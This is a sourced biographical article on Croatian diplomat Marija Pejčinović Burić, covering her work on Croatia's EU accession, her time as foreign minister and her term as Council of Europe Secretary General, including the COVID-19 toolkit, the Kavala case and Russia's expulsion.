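# Marija Pejčinović Burić: Croatian diplomat and Secretary General of the Council of Europe, 2019–2024

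## Education and work on Croatia's entry into the European Union, 1980–2016

Marija Pejčinović Burić (born 9 April 1963 in Mostar, in what is now Bosnia and Herzegovina) is a Croatian politician and diplomat, and a member of the centre-right Croatian Democratic Union (HDZ). She was Croatia's foreign minister from June 2017 to July 2019 and Secretary General of the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg, from 18 September 2019 to 18 September 2024. She was the second woman to hold the Strasbourg post, after Catherine Lalumière of France, according to europewatchdog.info. For most of the 25 years before she became a minister, she focused on Croatia's entry into the European Union, which she promoted from outside government, worked on as an official and followed as a member of parliament during the talks.

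### The Council of Europe and the European Union

The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union, though the two are easy to confuse. It was founded in 1949 to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and has had 46 member states since it expelled Russia in 2022. It works mainly through treaties, which bind only the states that ratify them, meaning that they consent to be bound after signing. The Committee of Ministers, made up of the member states' foreign ministers or their deputies, makes the organisation's decisions. The Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), made up of members of national parliaments, debates, passes non-binding resolutions and elects the Secretary General for a five-year term. The Secretary General heads the staff and represents the organisation in public.

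The European Union (EU) is separate from the Council of Europe. Its members have given it the power to make shared laws on trade, farming, competition and many other areas, so a country must rewrite much of its own legislation before it can join. Croatia joined the Council of Europe on 6 November 1996 (Council of Europe, *Croatian Foreign Minister addresses Parliamentary Assembly, praises shared values amid global crises*) but did not join the EU until 1 July 2013. The EU's European Council, where heads of state or government meet, and its Council of the European Union, where ministers meet, are also separate from the Council of Europe, which is based in Strasbourg.

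### Education and early work

Pejčinović Burić studied economics at the University of Zagreb from 1980 to 1985. She then spent three years learning languages in Paris, London and Salamanca, according to her official CV, the Council of Europe's *Biography of Marija Pejčinović Burić*. Her first job at home, from 1988, was in foreign trade at Končar Engineering in Zagreb.

In 1991 she became secretary general of Europe House Zagreb, a centre that ran seminars and published on European integration. She was also deputy secretary general of the European Movement Croatia, the national branch of an international association that campaigns for European unity. Croatian membership was then a distant idea, since the European Community and its member states recognised Croatia as independent only in January 1992. She took a diplomatic course at the foreign ministry that spring. In 1993–1994 she took a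 master's degree in Bruges and Warsaw at the College of Europe, a postgraduate school of European studies, with a thesis on EU enlargement.

According to some biographies, she returned to Končar after the degree. The CV lists her as director of Europe House from 1995 to 1997, and europewatchdog.info also states that she was there until 1997. She wrote a good deal in these years, including a 1994 piece on Phare, the EU's aid programme for former communist countries, which she later worked on as an official. From 1997 to 2000 she was director of corporate communications at Pliva, a Zagreb drug company, and edited its magazine.

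### How Croatia joined the EU, and her part in it

Pejčinović Burić entered government in 2000 as assistant minister in the Ministry of European Integration and sat on the team that negotiated Croatia's Stabilisation and Association Agreement with the EU. This treaty is the first formal step towards EU membership for countries in south-eastern Europe. The country promises to align its laws with the EU's and to build a free trade area with it, and in return gains the standing of a potential candidate. Talks opened at a summit in Zagreb on 24 November 2000, and the two sides signed the agreement on 29 October 2001. It took effect only on 1 February 2005 because every EU member's parliament had to ratify it.

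Croatia applied for EU membership on 21 February 2003, and the EU's ministers asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, for an opinion. According to the Croatian Foreign Ministry's *Croatia on the Road to the European Union* (2009), the Commission sent the government 4,560 questions about Croatia's institutions, economy and laws. The government had three months to answer them, and then received 184 more. The Commission gave a favourable opinion in April 2004, and the European Council made Croatia a candidate on 18 June 2004.

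In the same year, Pejčinović Burić became state secretary, the rank directly below minister, in the Ministry of European Integration. The Croatian Government's draft decision of September 2004, *Odluka o imenovanju voditelja i zamjenice voditelja Državnog izaslanstva za pregovore* (2004), shows that the minister there was Kolinda Grabar-Kitarović, later president of Croatia. Some accounts say Pejčinović Burić served under Miomir Žužul, but he was foreign minister. The foreign and European integration ministries merged in 2005 under Grabar-Kitarović, and Pejčinović Burić stayed on as state secretary until 2008.

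The European Council had set 16 March 2005 as the opening date for Croatia's membership talks, provided that Croatia co-operated fully with the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the United Nations court for the war crimes of the 1990s. This condition was outside the negotiators' control, and the member states could not agree to begin on that date. They reached a consensus on Croatia's co-operation on 3 October 2005, and the talks opened the same day.

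In accession negotiations, the candidate has to adopt the whole body of EU law, known as the *acquis*, and most of the bargaining concerns how fast it does so and with what temporary exceptions. The EU divides the *acquis* into 35 negotiating chapters by subject. In the first phase, screening, the two sides compare national law with EU law chapter by chapter; for Croatia this lasted until October 2006. The member states and the candidate then open each chapter at an intergovernmental conference and close it provisionally when they are satisfied.

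Croatia's State Delegation, under the minister, handled the political talks. A Negotiating Team dealt with the chapters at expert level, and working groups took part in the screening and drafted Croatia's positions. Pejčinović Burić began in the working group on free movement of capital (2005–2006). From 2006 to 2008 she was on the Negotiating Team, responsible for four chapters. In the table, the descriptions of the chapters' content are based on the European Commission's *Information on the Results of the EU Accession Negotiations with Croatia* (2011), and the dates are from the Croatian Foreign Ministry's chronology.

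| Chapter | What it covers | Opening and provisional closure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 External relations | Trade policy towards non-EU countries, development aid and humanitarian aid | 12 October 2007; 30 October 2008 |
| 31 Foreign, security and defence policy | Aligning with EU statements, taking part in EU actions, applying sanctions | Both after October 2009 |
| 34 Institutions | The new member's seats, votes and language in EU bodies | Both after October 2009 |
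| 35 Other issues | Matters that fit no other chapter, such as Croatia's share in the European Investment Bank | Both after October 2009 |

Only one of her four chapters, chapter 30, opened while she was a negotiator, and it was one of the lighter ones. It consists mostly of EU rules that apply directly, without new national laws. It was provisionally closed in the year she left the team, but the CV gives no months, so it is unclear whether she was still in charge of it. Chapter 35 is left until the end of every accession. Croatia obtained its terms under chapter 34, including 12 seats in the European Parliament until 2014 and seven votes in the Council of the European Union, after she had left. Her portfolio never included the areas that the Commission singled out for monitoring up to accession, such as the courts, corruption and the loss-making shipyards.

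Her other duties were perhaps as important. She chaired the Croatian side of the committee that monitored the Stabilisation and Association Agreement from 2006 to 2008. She also made Croatia's case abroad, which mattered because every member state had a say in its accession. In June 2006, for example, she briefed a state secretary of North Rhine-Westphalia on the screening and the membership criteria, according to the Croatian Foreign Ministry's *State Secretary Pejčinović Burić visited Düsseldorf, North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany* (2006). She was national co-ordinator for ISPA, an EU fund for transport and environmental projects, from 2004 to 2006, and for EU assistance as a whole in 2005–2006.

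She returned to that last job in an article for the journal *Croatian Public Administration*, *Učinkovitost korištenja pretpristupnim fondovima Europske unije u Hrvatskoj* (2010) ("The efficiency of using EU pre-accession funds in Croatia"). She examined how well Croatian institutions had spent the aid that the EU gives to future members. She left out the €382 million that the EU sent in the 1990s because it was managed from Brussels and so couldn't be used to judge Croatian administration. Later programmes gave Croatian officials more and more of the work. Croatia went through the stages of accession so quickly that it had to run five programmes at once, each with its own rules, which she believed no other candidate had ever done. The same people often did the daily work and built the new systems. They were also badly paid for their skills, and she considered keeping them one of the hardest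 problems.

She measured success by the share of the money under contract at the contracting deadline and by the share actually paid out, which she called the real test. The contracted share was above 85% for three of the programmes and 62% for SAPARD, the farming fund. The share paid out was over 90% for CARDS (the first of the five programmes Croatia used), 79% for Phare's 2005 allocation and 47% for SAPARD. She rated the overall result "good", and gave extra credit because the programmes had constantly changed.

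That reading is generous, since by her own account anything above 80% counted as very good, and SAPARD was far below that. She had also run part of the system. But she reported that the Commission had found shortcomings in early 2008 and imposed strict temporary conditions, which Croatia met within the year. She also warned that the harder test would come after accession, when Croatia would be paying into the EU budget and towns and regions would have to find projects worth funding.

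The talks ended on 30 June 2011, and Croatia became a member two years later.

### In the Sabor and the Parliamentary Assembly

Pejčinović Burić sat in the Sabor, the Croatian parliament, for the HDZ from 2008 to 2011. Her committees included the National Committee, which monitored the accession talks and gave opinions on Croatia's negotiating positions, so she helped oversee work she had recently been doing. She also led the Croatian delegations to the joint committee of the Croatian and European parliaments and to the NATO Parliamentary Assembly.

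Her first post in the Council of Europe's institutions was in the Parliamentary Assembly. The Croatian Parliament's *Marija Pejčinović Burić (HDZ)* lists her as a deputy (substitute) member of the Croatian delegation. She joined the Assembly's economic committee, chaired the sub-committee on development and became rapporteur on youth unemployment, responsible for drafting the committee's report.

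Pejčinović Burić presented the resulting paper, *Reversing the sharp decline in youth employment*, in June 2011. Youth unemployment in the EU had risen from 14.9% in early 2008 to 20.9% at the end of 2010; in Croatia it rose from 25.0% to 30.7% between 2009 and 2010. She attributed much of this to a mismatch between what schools taught and what employers needed. The financial crisis had made things worse because about 40% of young workers were on temporary contracts in 2007, against 18% of other workers, and firms in difficulty could cut these staff by not renewing their contracts.

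Pejčinović Burić concluded that a country with good vocational training did not need to loosen its employment law, which some economists favoured as a way to make hiring less risky. She conceded that young people moved from school to work more smoothly in lightly regulated markets. But Germany and Austria had strict rules and some of the lowest youth unemployment in Europe, and she credited their apprenticeships, which alternate study with paid work. She wanted tax breaks to go first to firms that took on unskilled apprentices, and a minimum wage for apprentices so that firms could not use them as cheap labour.

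Other proposals were tougher on young people. She argued that benefits should come with conditions, as in Denmark, where claimants had an interview in the first week and a placement by the third. After a set number of unjustified refusals, a claimant would have to accept the next job or give up the benefit. She also suggested limiting university places in fields with poor job prospects, at least temporarily, and adding one day of work a week to academic courses.

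On 24 June 2011 the Assembly adopted a resolution based on her draft and with the same title, PACE's *Reversing the sharp decline in youth employment* (2011). The members kept most of her wording, but they called for immediate measures where she had asked governments to treat youth employment as a "medium-term priority". They also added a request for assisted employment for the most vulnerable. The benefit sanctions and the limits on university places are not in the resolution because she had put them only in the explanatory memorandum, the part of a report that goes out in the rapporteur's name and on which the Assembly does not vote. They are therefore better evidence of her own views than the resolution is.

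### Consultancy, 2013–2016

Her term in the Sabor ended in 2011. She taught civil servants about the Lisbon Treaty, the basis of the EU's current rules, in 2012–2013, and represented Croatia on the permanent council of the Francophonie, the organisation of French-speaking countries, until 2015. From 2013 she worked as an independent consultant on European policy. The EU, the United Nations Development Programme or individual governments funded her clients' projects, which were in countries that hoped to join the EU or bordered it. Croatia had just completed the accession process that some of these countries were starting, which presumably made a former Croatian negotiator useful to them. She gave up the consultancy in November 2016 to return to the foreign ministry as state secretary.

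## Foreign minister and candidate for Secretary General, 2016–2019

Pejčinović Burić returned to the foreign ministry as state secretary under Davor Ivo Stier, the foreign minister in Andrej Plenković's government, and succeeded him seven months later. The HDZ had fallen out with its coalition partner, the centre-right party Most, and in June 2017 it stayed in power through a deal with the liberal Croatian People's Party. Stier, a staunch conservative, resigned and returned to parliament to promote "Christian democratic values", as Fox News reported in *Croatia foreign minister quits to focus on party activities*. Plenković named Pejčinović Burić as Stier's successor on television that evening. He said he had sensed "certain reservations" in Stier and wanted the HDZ firmly in the centre right, according to the Croatian news agency Hina's *Marija Pejcinovic Buric to be Croatia's new foreign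 minister*.

The Sabor confirmed her on 19 June 2017, and she took over the ministry two days later. She also became a deputy prime minister. Some biographies call her "First Deputy Prime Minister", but "Deputy Prime Minister" is better supported. The Croatian Parliament's *Izvješće o prestanku mirovanja zastupničkog mandata zastupnika Davora Ive Stiera* (2017), a committee report written in June 2017, uses only *potpredsjednica*, "deputy prime minister". The Council of Europe's *PEJČINOVIĆ BURIĆ Marija* (2018) lists three other deputies alongside her and ranks none of them first.

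### The border with Slovenia

The border dispute with Slovenia reached a crisis in her second week. The two countries had agreed on more than 90% of their land border, but still disputed the rest, the bay that Slovenia calls Piran, and Slovenia's access to the open sea. In 2009 they agreed to submit the dispute to binding arbitration by a tribunal in The Hague. In July 2015, newspapers reported on intercepted phone calls in which Slovenia's representative and the arbitrator Slovenia had appointed discussed confidential information about the tribunal's deliberations. Both resigned. After a unanimous vote in the Sabor, Croatia declared the agreement at an end.

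The central question in the dispute was whether Croatia could terminate the agreement. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may end a treaty if the other side commits a material breach, meaning one that defeats the treaty's purpose. Croatia set out its position in letters and did not attend the hearing. In June 2016 the tribunal, with two new members, ruled unanimously that Slovenia had broken the agreement but that Croatia had no right to terminate it, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Tribunal Issues Partial Award* (2016). The tribunal thought the damage was repairable, since the arbitrator had gone and nobody doubted the new panel's independence. The two documents he had circulated contained nothing that the parties had not already argued.

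Pejčinović Burić kept the position she had inherited. On 28 June 2017, the day before the arbitration tribunal's final award, she told foreign diplomats that Croatia would not consider itself bound by it. Croatia's embassy in The Hague would not accept a written copy, according to the Croatian Foreign Ministry's *FM Pejčinović Burić discusses Arbitration Tribunal's decision with diplomatic corps* (2017). She promised that Croatia would take no unilateral steps and asked other governments to press for talks instead of implementation.

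The award gave Croatia part of what it wanted. On land, the tribunal accepted Croatia's argument that the border follows the Dragonja river. In the bay, Croatia had asked for a line down the middle and Slovenia had claimed all of it. The tribunal gave Slovenia the larger part, with about three-quarters of the bay's mouth. It also created a "junction area" about 2.5 nautical miles wide in Croatia's territorial sea, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Tribunal Determines Land and Maritime Boundaries in Final Award* (2017). Ships and aircraft of any country could cross this area on their way to or from Slovenia, and Croatia could not stop or board them.

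Slovenia began to apply the award at the end of 2017, when the six-month period to implement it ended. Pejčinović Burić's response in a television interview was unusually sharp for her. She said that the border dated from 1991, that no Slovenian law could apply on Croatian territory, and that Croatia would "protect itself by all means at its disposal" (European Interest, *Brussels enters Slovenia-Croatia border row*). She was referring to police protection for Croatian fishermen.

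At sea, each country now treated the other's boats as intruders. According to the Slovenian government's *Two years after the entry into force of the arbitral award* (2019), 2,470 vessels entered Slovenian waters in 2018, and 1,130 of them belonged to the Croatian security authorities. Slovenian fisheries inspectors issued 175 fines to Croatian fishermen in two years. Slovenia also paid the legal costs of its own fishermen in Croatian proceedings, of which there were at least 494. These figures come only from Slovenia and are based on the border that Croatia rejected.

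In March 2018 Slovenia announced it would sue Croatia at the Court of Justice of the European Union for breaking EU law, including fisheries rules. Pejčinović Burić replied that there were "neither grounds nor reasons" for a lawsuit because the border was a bilateral matter outside EU law, according to Total Croatia News' *Slovenia Has No Grounds or Reasons to Sue Croatia* (2018). Slovenia sued on 13 July, and in December Croatia asked the court to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction.

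In January 2020, after she had left office, the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted the position she had defended for Croatia, that it had no jurisdiction over Slovenia's case. *Judgment in Case C-457/18 Slovenia v Croatia* (2020) explains that every breach of EU law Slovenia alleged depended on the award, which came from an agreement to which the EU was not a party. The judges did not rule on whether the award was valid, and the tribunal's 2016 ruling against Croatia on validity still stood. They also reminded both states of their duty to "strive sincerely" for a definitive legal solution.

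Her offer of dialogue also had limits. Slovenia proposed joint bodies to mark out the border in December 2017 and November 2018, but had received no reply by June 2019. These bodies would have carried out the award, so Croatia could hardly have joined them without giving up its position. Slovenia's prime minister, Miro Cerar, maintained that the award was "final and binding", and his guests from the Benelux countries backed him, according to The Slovenia Times' *Cerar asserts Croatia border issue no longer bilateral affair*. One of those guests was Didier Reynders, the Belgian foreign minister, who would later run against her for Secretary General.

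### Croats in Bosnia and Herzegovina

Bosnia and Herzegovina has a three-member presidency, with one Bosniak, one Croat and one Serb. Voters in the Federation, the mostly Bosniak and Croat part of the country, elect the Bosniak and Croat members, and each voter can choose a candidate for either seat. Bosniaks are the larger group, so their votes can decide who represents the Croats.

In March 2018 in Mostar, where she was born, Pejčinović Burić said that the Croat member of Bosnia's presidency "should be elected by Croats", according to Total Croatia News (2018). She spoke after meeting Dragan Čović, who held that seat and led the HDZ's sister party. She argued that the right of Croats to choose their own representatives was rooted in the Dayton Accords, the 1995 peace agreement that contains Bosnia's constitution.

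Čović lost to Željko Komšić of the Democratic Front on 7 October. According to the Croatian Foreign Ministry's *FM attends FAC, Eastern Partnership meetings* (2018), Pejčinović Burić told EU foreign ministers eight days later that the Croats had been unable to elect their legitimate representative for the third time since Dayton. She asked them to put the subject on their agenda, and they discussed it on 19 November.

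She gave her fullest argument there, which Total Croatia News reported in *Croatia Informs EU of Concerns about Legal Representation of Bosnian Croats* (2018). She wanted Bosnia to proceed in stages, while some member states wanted it to settle everything at once through the reforms required for EU membership. Bosnia would first apply a ruling of its Constitutional Court and amend the election law to match, then turn to the EU reforms once it had working governments at all levels. Bosnia's constitution names three constituent peoples, and she considered that beyond question for the time being: "One can only ask when and how to change BiH's structure in the future." She acknowledged that some governments disagreed with her because Europe was moving towards a "civic principle", under which citizens vote as individuals and ethnicity plays no part.

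Critics disputed both the legal claim and Croatia's standing to make it. N1 pointed out in *FM talks to EU ministers about status of Croats in Bosnia* (2018) that Bosnia's constitution does not require members of the presidency to be elected by voters from their own ethnic group. Valentin Inzko, the international official who oversees the peace agreement, understood why Croats were unhappy but noted that Komšić's election was as lawful as Čović's had been four years earlier under the same rules. Vesna Pusić, a former Croatian foreign minister, observed that two-thirds of the Croats entitled to vote had not supported Čović. She asked how Croatians would react if Serbia, Slovenia or Hungary demanded changes to Croatia's constitution and electoral law, according to Total Croatia News' *Bosnian Elections Still a Topic for Croatia's Politicians* (2018).

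Pusić's figure is weaker than it looks because it counts Croats who did not vote, and Čović may still have won most of the Croat votes cast. The legal objection is harder to answer, because the Constitutional Court ruling that Pejčinović Burić relied on concerned how deputies are chosen from the cantons for the House of Peoples, the upper house of the Federation parliament. It did not change how voters elect the presidency. Her case for a Croat member chosen by Croats therefore relied more on the spirit of the Dayton Agreement than on its text.

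Her order of priorities also pushed back another judgment, *Sejdić and Finci*. In that 2009 ruling, on a case brought by a Roma man and a Jewish man, the European Court of Human Rights found that Bosnia violated the European Convention on Human Rights by allowing only Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs to run for the presidency. Bosnian politicians who rejected ethnic politics wanted to start with that judgment, while nationalists insisted on the Constitutional Court's, according to N1's *Croatia supports election law change in Bosnia*. Pejčinović Burić favored the Constitutional Court ruling while chairing the Committee of Ministers, which supervises whether states carry out the European Court's judgments.

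### The Istanbul Convention and the migration compact

The two most divisive international texts in Croatia in 2018 were the Istanbul Convention and the UN's Global Compact for Safe, Orderly and Regular Migration. Pejčinović Burić was a member of the government that made the decisions on both, but others led the public argument.

In 2013 Croatia had signed the Istanbul Convention, which obliges states to prevent violence against women, protect victims and prosecute offenders. Catholic bishops, conservative groups and part of the HDZ objected to its definition of gender as a set of socially constructed roles, which they feared would bring "gender ideology" into schools and weaken the constitutional definition of marriage as the union of a man and a woman. Plenković's government issued an interpretative declaration that the convention required neither. This did not satisfy the opponents, who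 held large protests, but the Sabor approved ratification on 13 April 2018 by 110 votes to 30. Croatia completed the ratification in Strasbourg in June, and the convention took effect in Croatia on 1 October. Opponents collected signatures for a referendum to reverse the decision, but too few were valid.

The migration compact is a list of shared aims for managing migration, such as better data, safer routes and co-operation on returns. Critics across Europe feared that it would turn migration into a right and that courts would gradually treat its promises as obligations. In Croatia the best-known sceptic was President Kolinda Grabar-Kitarović, once Pejčinović Burić's minister, who declared that she would not sign it. The government replied that the compact was not legally binding and affirmed each state's right to set its own migration policy. Governments adopted the text, without signing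 it, at a conference in Marrakesh in December 2018. Croatia sent its interior minister, Davor Božinović, and voted for the compact at the UN General Assembly later that month. Speaking to EU ministers in October, Pejčinović Burić had called for a "strategic, comprehensive and integrated approach" to migration and pointed to Croatia's co-operation with its neighbours in south-eastern Europe.

### Chairing the Committee of Ministers

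Croatia took over the chair of the Committee of Ministers from Denmark on 18 May 2018 and handed it to Finland on 21 November. It was Croatia's first turn in 22 years of membership. The chair passes to a different member state every six months, and that country's foreign minister presides. Ambassadors in Strasbourg do most of the work between ministers' meetings. The chair can choose themes, host conferences and look for compromises, but cannot make decisions alone.

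Croatia chose four themes: fighting corruption, protecting national minorities and vulnerable groups, strengthening local government, and preserving cultural heritage. Pejčinović Burić opened a conference on minorities on 18 June.

The results of Croatia's chairmanship are harder to identify. The Croatian Foreign Ministry's *Deputy PM, FM elected Council of Europe Secretary General* (2019) calls it successful without naming any achievements, and six months is a short time to change policy in an organisation of 47 states. The largest problem of the period, Russia's dispute with the Parliamentary Assembly, was still unresolved when Croatia handed over the chairmanship. The role clearly gave Pejčinović Burić half a year of dealing with the governments that would soon draw up the shortlist for Secretary General.

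### The 2019 election

Thorbjørn Jagland, a former prime minister of Norway, was nearing the end of his second term as Secretary General. Governments nominated candidates to replace him, the Committee of Ministers interviewed them and drew up a shortlist, and the Assembly chose from it by secret ballot. Croatia nominated Pejčinović Burić soon after its chairmanship ended, and she campaigned for about six months.

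Besides Pejčinović Burić and Reynders, the candidates were Andrius Kubilius, a former prime minister of Lithuania, and Dora Bakoyannis, a former foreign minister of Greece. The Committee of Ministers interviewed the four separately in March and shortlisted Pejčinović Burić and Reynders, according to Hina's *Croatia's FM Pejčinović Burić becomes 14th Secretary General of Council of Europe*. This probably helped her, because Kubilius and Bakoyannis also came from parties in the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), while Reynders was a liberal. The EPP's members in the Assembly now had only one candidate of their own.

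In her programme she stressed dialogue among the member states and between the organisation's main bodies. The theme was safe, but it was also timely because the Assembly and the Committee of Ministers disagreed over Russia.

Reynders was long the favourite, and the result on 26 June 2019 came as a surprise, according to Agence Europe's *Many challenges await Croatian Marija Pejčinović Burić*. Pejčinović Burić won by 159 votes to 105. PACE's *Marija Pejčinović Burić elected Secretary General of the Council of Europe* gives the total as 264 votes cast, but Brussels Express' *Didier Reynders not elected as the new Secretary General* (2019) refers to 268 members. The most likely explanation is that 268 members submitted ballots and four were blank or spoiled, so they did not count as votes cast.

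### Did Russia's return decide it?

The Assembly had suspended the Russian delegation's voting rights in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. Russian members stopped attending, and in 2017 Russia stopped paying its contribution to the budget. It also threatened to leave the organisation if its delegation could not vote for Jagland's successor. Supporters of a compromise argued that people in Russia would lose access to the European Court of Human Rights if Russia left. Opponents, led by the Ukrainian delegation, replied that Russia had met none of the Assembly's demands and that giving way would reward blackmail.

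In the early hours of 25 June the Assembly voted 118 to 62 to change its rules and let the Russian delegation return. It confirmed the delegation's credentials on 26 June, the day of the election. (Russia was expelled in 2022, less than three years later.) Brussels Express wrote that the election result seemed to reflect the decision on Russia, but it offered no evidence beyond the timing.

The vote count rules out the simplest version of this claim. Even if all 18 Russian members voted for Pejčinović Burić, she would have won by 141 to 105 without them. And if all 118 supporters of Russia's return also voted for her, another 23 votes must have come from elsewhere.

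Some members may have thought that Pejčinović Burić would be easier for Russia to work with than Reynders, and only 28 of her voters would have had to switch sides to reverse the result. But nobody can test whether this affected the outcome, because the ballot was secret. There is no record of how any member or delegation voted, so even members who later described their vote could not prove it.

At a press conference with Plenković after the vote, Pejčinović Burić said she had won "almost a two-thirds majority" and so must have had support from groups other than the EPP, according to Diplomacy & Commerce's *Council of Europe Facing Huge Challenges*. Her share was 60%, and two-thirds would have required 176 votes, but her conclusion is still reasonable because the EPP group was well short of a majority in the Assembly. She and Plenković also credited her win to the good impression Croatia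 had made as chair. That is plausible, though both had good reason to say so, and the ambassadors who worked with her would have known more about the chairmanship than the members of parliament who voted.

She also called herself the first Secretary General from Central and Eastern Europe. Three Austrians had already held the post, so the claim is true only if "Central and Eastern Europe" means the former communist countries. Plenković called her election Croatia's biggest ever diplomatic success, according to Emerging Europe's *Croatian Marija Pejčinović Burić elected secretary general of the Council of Europe*. She promised to pay particular attention to discrimination, especially against women and children.

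Gordan Grlić Radman succeeded her as foreign minister on 19 July 2019. She took office in Strasbourg on 18 September, the date the Assembly had set, although her ministry had announced that she would start on 1 October.

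## Five years as Secretary General and the handover to Alain Berset, 2019–2024

During Pejčinović Burić's five years in Strasbourg, the Council of Europe went through a pandemic, expelled a member for the first time and held its first summit in 18 years. Her part in these events varied widely, because the Secretary General can act alone on some matters but must leave others to the Committee of Ministers.

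### The powers of the office

The Secretary General appoints all staff except the Deputy Secretary General, who is elected by the Assembly, according to *The Secretariat* (2012) from CVCE, a Luxembourg archive on European integration. She also manages the work programme and budget, though Europewatchdog.info's *The Secretariat of the Council of Europe* notes that she does so on behalf of the Committee of Ministers. She can make proposals to governments, issue guidance and speak in public.

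The Secretary General's one power to demand something from a state comes from Article 52 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires any state that is party to the convention to explain, on request, how its law puts the convention into effect. Pejčinović Burić used this power against Poland on 7 December 2021, two weeks after Poland's Constitutional Court challenged the authority of the European Court of Human Rights to decide whether national judges had been lawfully appointed. She gave the Polish government three months to reply.

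ECHR Blog's *Secretary General Inquires on the Situation in Poland* (2021) read the article as requiring a state to give truthful and detailed answers. But Secretaries General had rarely used it, and there seemed to be no clear procedure for handling late or poor answers. The article lets the Secretary General ask questions, and any pressure on the state comes from the publicity.

Only the Committee of Ministers can suspend or expel a member. It can also take a state back to the European Court for failing to carry out a judgment.

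This division matters when reading the Council of Europe's own tribute to her, *Marija Pejčinović Burić*, part of a project celebrating 75 women in the organisation's history. The tribute praises her "sense of purpose, distinction and integrity". It credits her with the COVID-19 toolkit, a part in Russia's expulsion, the Reykjavik summit and the contact group on Belarus, but does not mention Poland or Turkey.

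### The COVID-19 toolkit

On 7 April 2020, with much of Europe under lockdown, Pejčinović Burić sent all 47 member states a guide, issued in her own name, to respecting human rights during the pandemic. "We should not let it destroy our core values and free societies," she said of the virus, according to the Council of Europe's *Coronavirus* (2020).

The toolkit first covered derogation, the procedure for setting aside some of a state's obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights in an emergency. The second part covered emergency powers, which had to be proportionate to the threat and limited in time. The third covered individual rights, including privacy, education and the protection of vulnerable groups from discrimination, and the last covered crime and its victims, especially victims of gender-based violence.

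Under the Council of Europe's COVID-19 toolkit for member states, governments could punish the malicious spreading of disinformation after the fact and answer it with information campaigns. Banning topics in advance, closing media outlets or blocking online platforms was justified "only in the most exceptional circumstances" (Ó Fathaigh, 2020, *Council of Europe issues toolkit for member states during COVID-19 crisis*). Journalists, doctors, activists and the public had to be free to criticise the official response. Journalists were also to "convey authoritative messages" and avoid unverified stories, which could conflict with their freedom to criticise, since early reports of a government's mistakes are often hard to verify.

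Ó Fathaigh, a media law researcher, considered the guidance important. Its effect is hard to measure because it was not binding and governments were receiving similar advice from many other sources. *Posts Tagged 'Corona virus'* (2020), on the Human Rights Defenders blog, summarised a survey from the website Just Security, which found that human rights bodies had issued more than 150 statements on the pandemic by late May. It called the survey "in some ways rather critical" of these bodies, but the criticism did not single out her toolkit. In its favour, the toolkit drew on the case law of a court whose judgments bind the governments that received it.

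### Turkey, the Istanbul Convention and Osman Kavala

Turkey, which in 2012 became the first country to ratify the Istanbul Convention, announced on 20 March 2021 that it was leaving. The same day, in *Secretary General responds to Turkey‘s announced withdrawal from the Istanbul Convention* (2021), Pejčinović Burić called this "devastating news" and "a huge setback" to the protection of women in Turkey and beyond. The next day she issued a joint statement with Heiko Maas, the German foreign minister, who was chairing the Committee of Ministers, and Rik Daems, the Assembly's president. They regretted that Turkey had decided this without any debate in its parliament, Turkish Minute reported.

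Neither she nor the Committee could stop the withdrawal, because states can leave the convention by giving notice. The withdrawal took effect that July.

The case of Osman Kavala was different because Turkey had no right to refuse to release him. Kavala is a businessman and human rights defender whom Turkey has held since 18 October 2017. The authorities suspected him of trying to overthrow the government in connection with the Gezi Park protests of 2013 and the attempted coup of 2016. In December 2019, three months into Pejčinović Burić's term, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Turkey must release him, but Turkey kept him in detention.

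On 2 February 2022 the Committee of Ministers asked the Court whether Turkey had failed to carry out the Kavala judgment. The Committee has been able to make such referrals, by a two-thirds majority, since 2010. It had done so only once before, over the Azerbaijani opposition politician Ilgar Mammadov, according to the European Implementation Network's *Update on the Infringement Proceedings in the case of Osman Kavala*. The Court ruled on 11 July that Turkey had broken its obligation and had acted in bad faith.

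Pejčinović Burić joined Simon Coveney, the Irish foreign minister then chairing the Committee of Ministers, and Tiny Kox, the president of the Parliamentary Assembly, in calling for Osman Kavala's "immediate release". Their joint statement, published by the Council of Europe as *ECHR judgment in the case Kavala v. Türkiye* (2022), also said that the case would stay with the Committee.

In September 2022, Human Rights Watch, the International Commission of Jurists and the Turkey Human Rights Litigation Support Project urged the Committee of Ministers, which had the power to act, to take further steps. They saw Turkey's refusal as a serious threat to the whole convention system.

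Kavala was still in prison when her term ended and remains there. On 25 August 2026 the European Court of Human Rights (2026) ruled for a third time, by 15 votes to 2, that Turkey had violated his rights. It held that his conviction was null and void under the convention and that Turkey had to free him as soon as possible. Three weeks later the Committee deplored his continued detention and gave itself until December to consider further action. In November an Istanbul court again refused to apply the ruling, saying he had not exhausted his remedies in Turkey. Bianet's *Yargı, AİHM'nin Osman Kavala'yı tahliye kararına uymayı bir kez daha reddetti* (2026) notes that the European Court had already rejected that argument. His lawyers have since filed a complaint with the body that oversees Turkish judges, Bianet reported on 6 December.

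### Russia's expulsion

Article 3 of the Statute, the Council of Europe's founding treaty, requires every member to accept the rule of law and human rights. Article 8 allows the Committee of Ministers to suspend a state that seriously violates Article 3, ask it to withdraw and, if necessary, end its membership. After Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the whole procedure took three weeks.

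| Date in 2022 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Pejčinović Burić | Condemned the invasion as a "flagrant violation" of the Statute |
| 25 February | Committee of Ministers | Suspended Russia's rights of representation, after consulting the Assembly |
| 10 March | Committee of Ministers | Asked the Assembly for its opinion on going further |
| 15 March | Russian government | Notified Pejčinović Burić that it was leaving |
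| 15 March | Parliamentary Assembly | Declared unanimously that Russia could no longer be a member |
| 16 March | Committee of Ministers | Ended Russia's membership with immediate effect |

The tribute's claim that she "swiftly condemned the invasion, leading to Russia's expulsion" has some truth to it. Agence Europe's *Council of Europe statutory bodies prepare coordinated response to Russia’s attack* describes her as "paving the way" for suspension or exclusion by accusing Russia of violating the Statute, because a serious violation is the condition for using Article 8. But the Committee also took its first decisions on the invasion on 24 February, and only it could suspend or expel a member.

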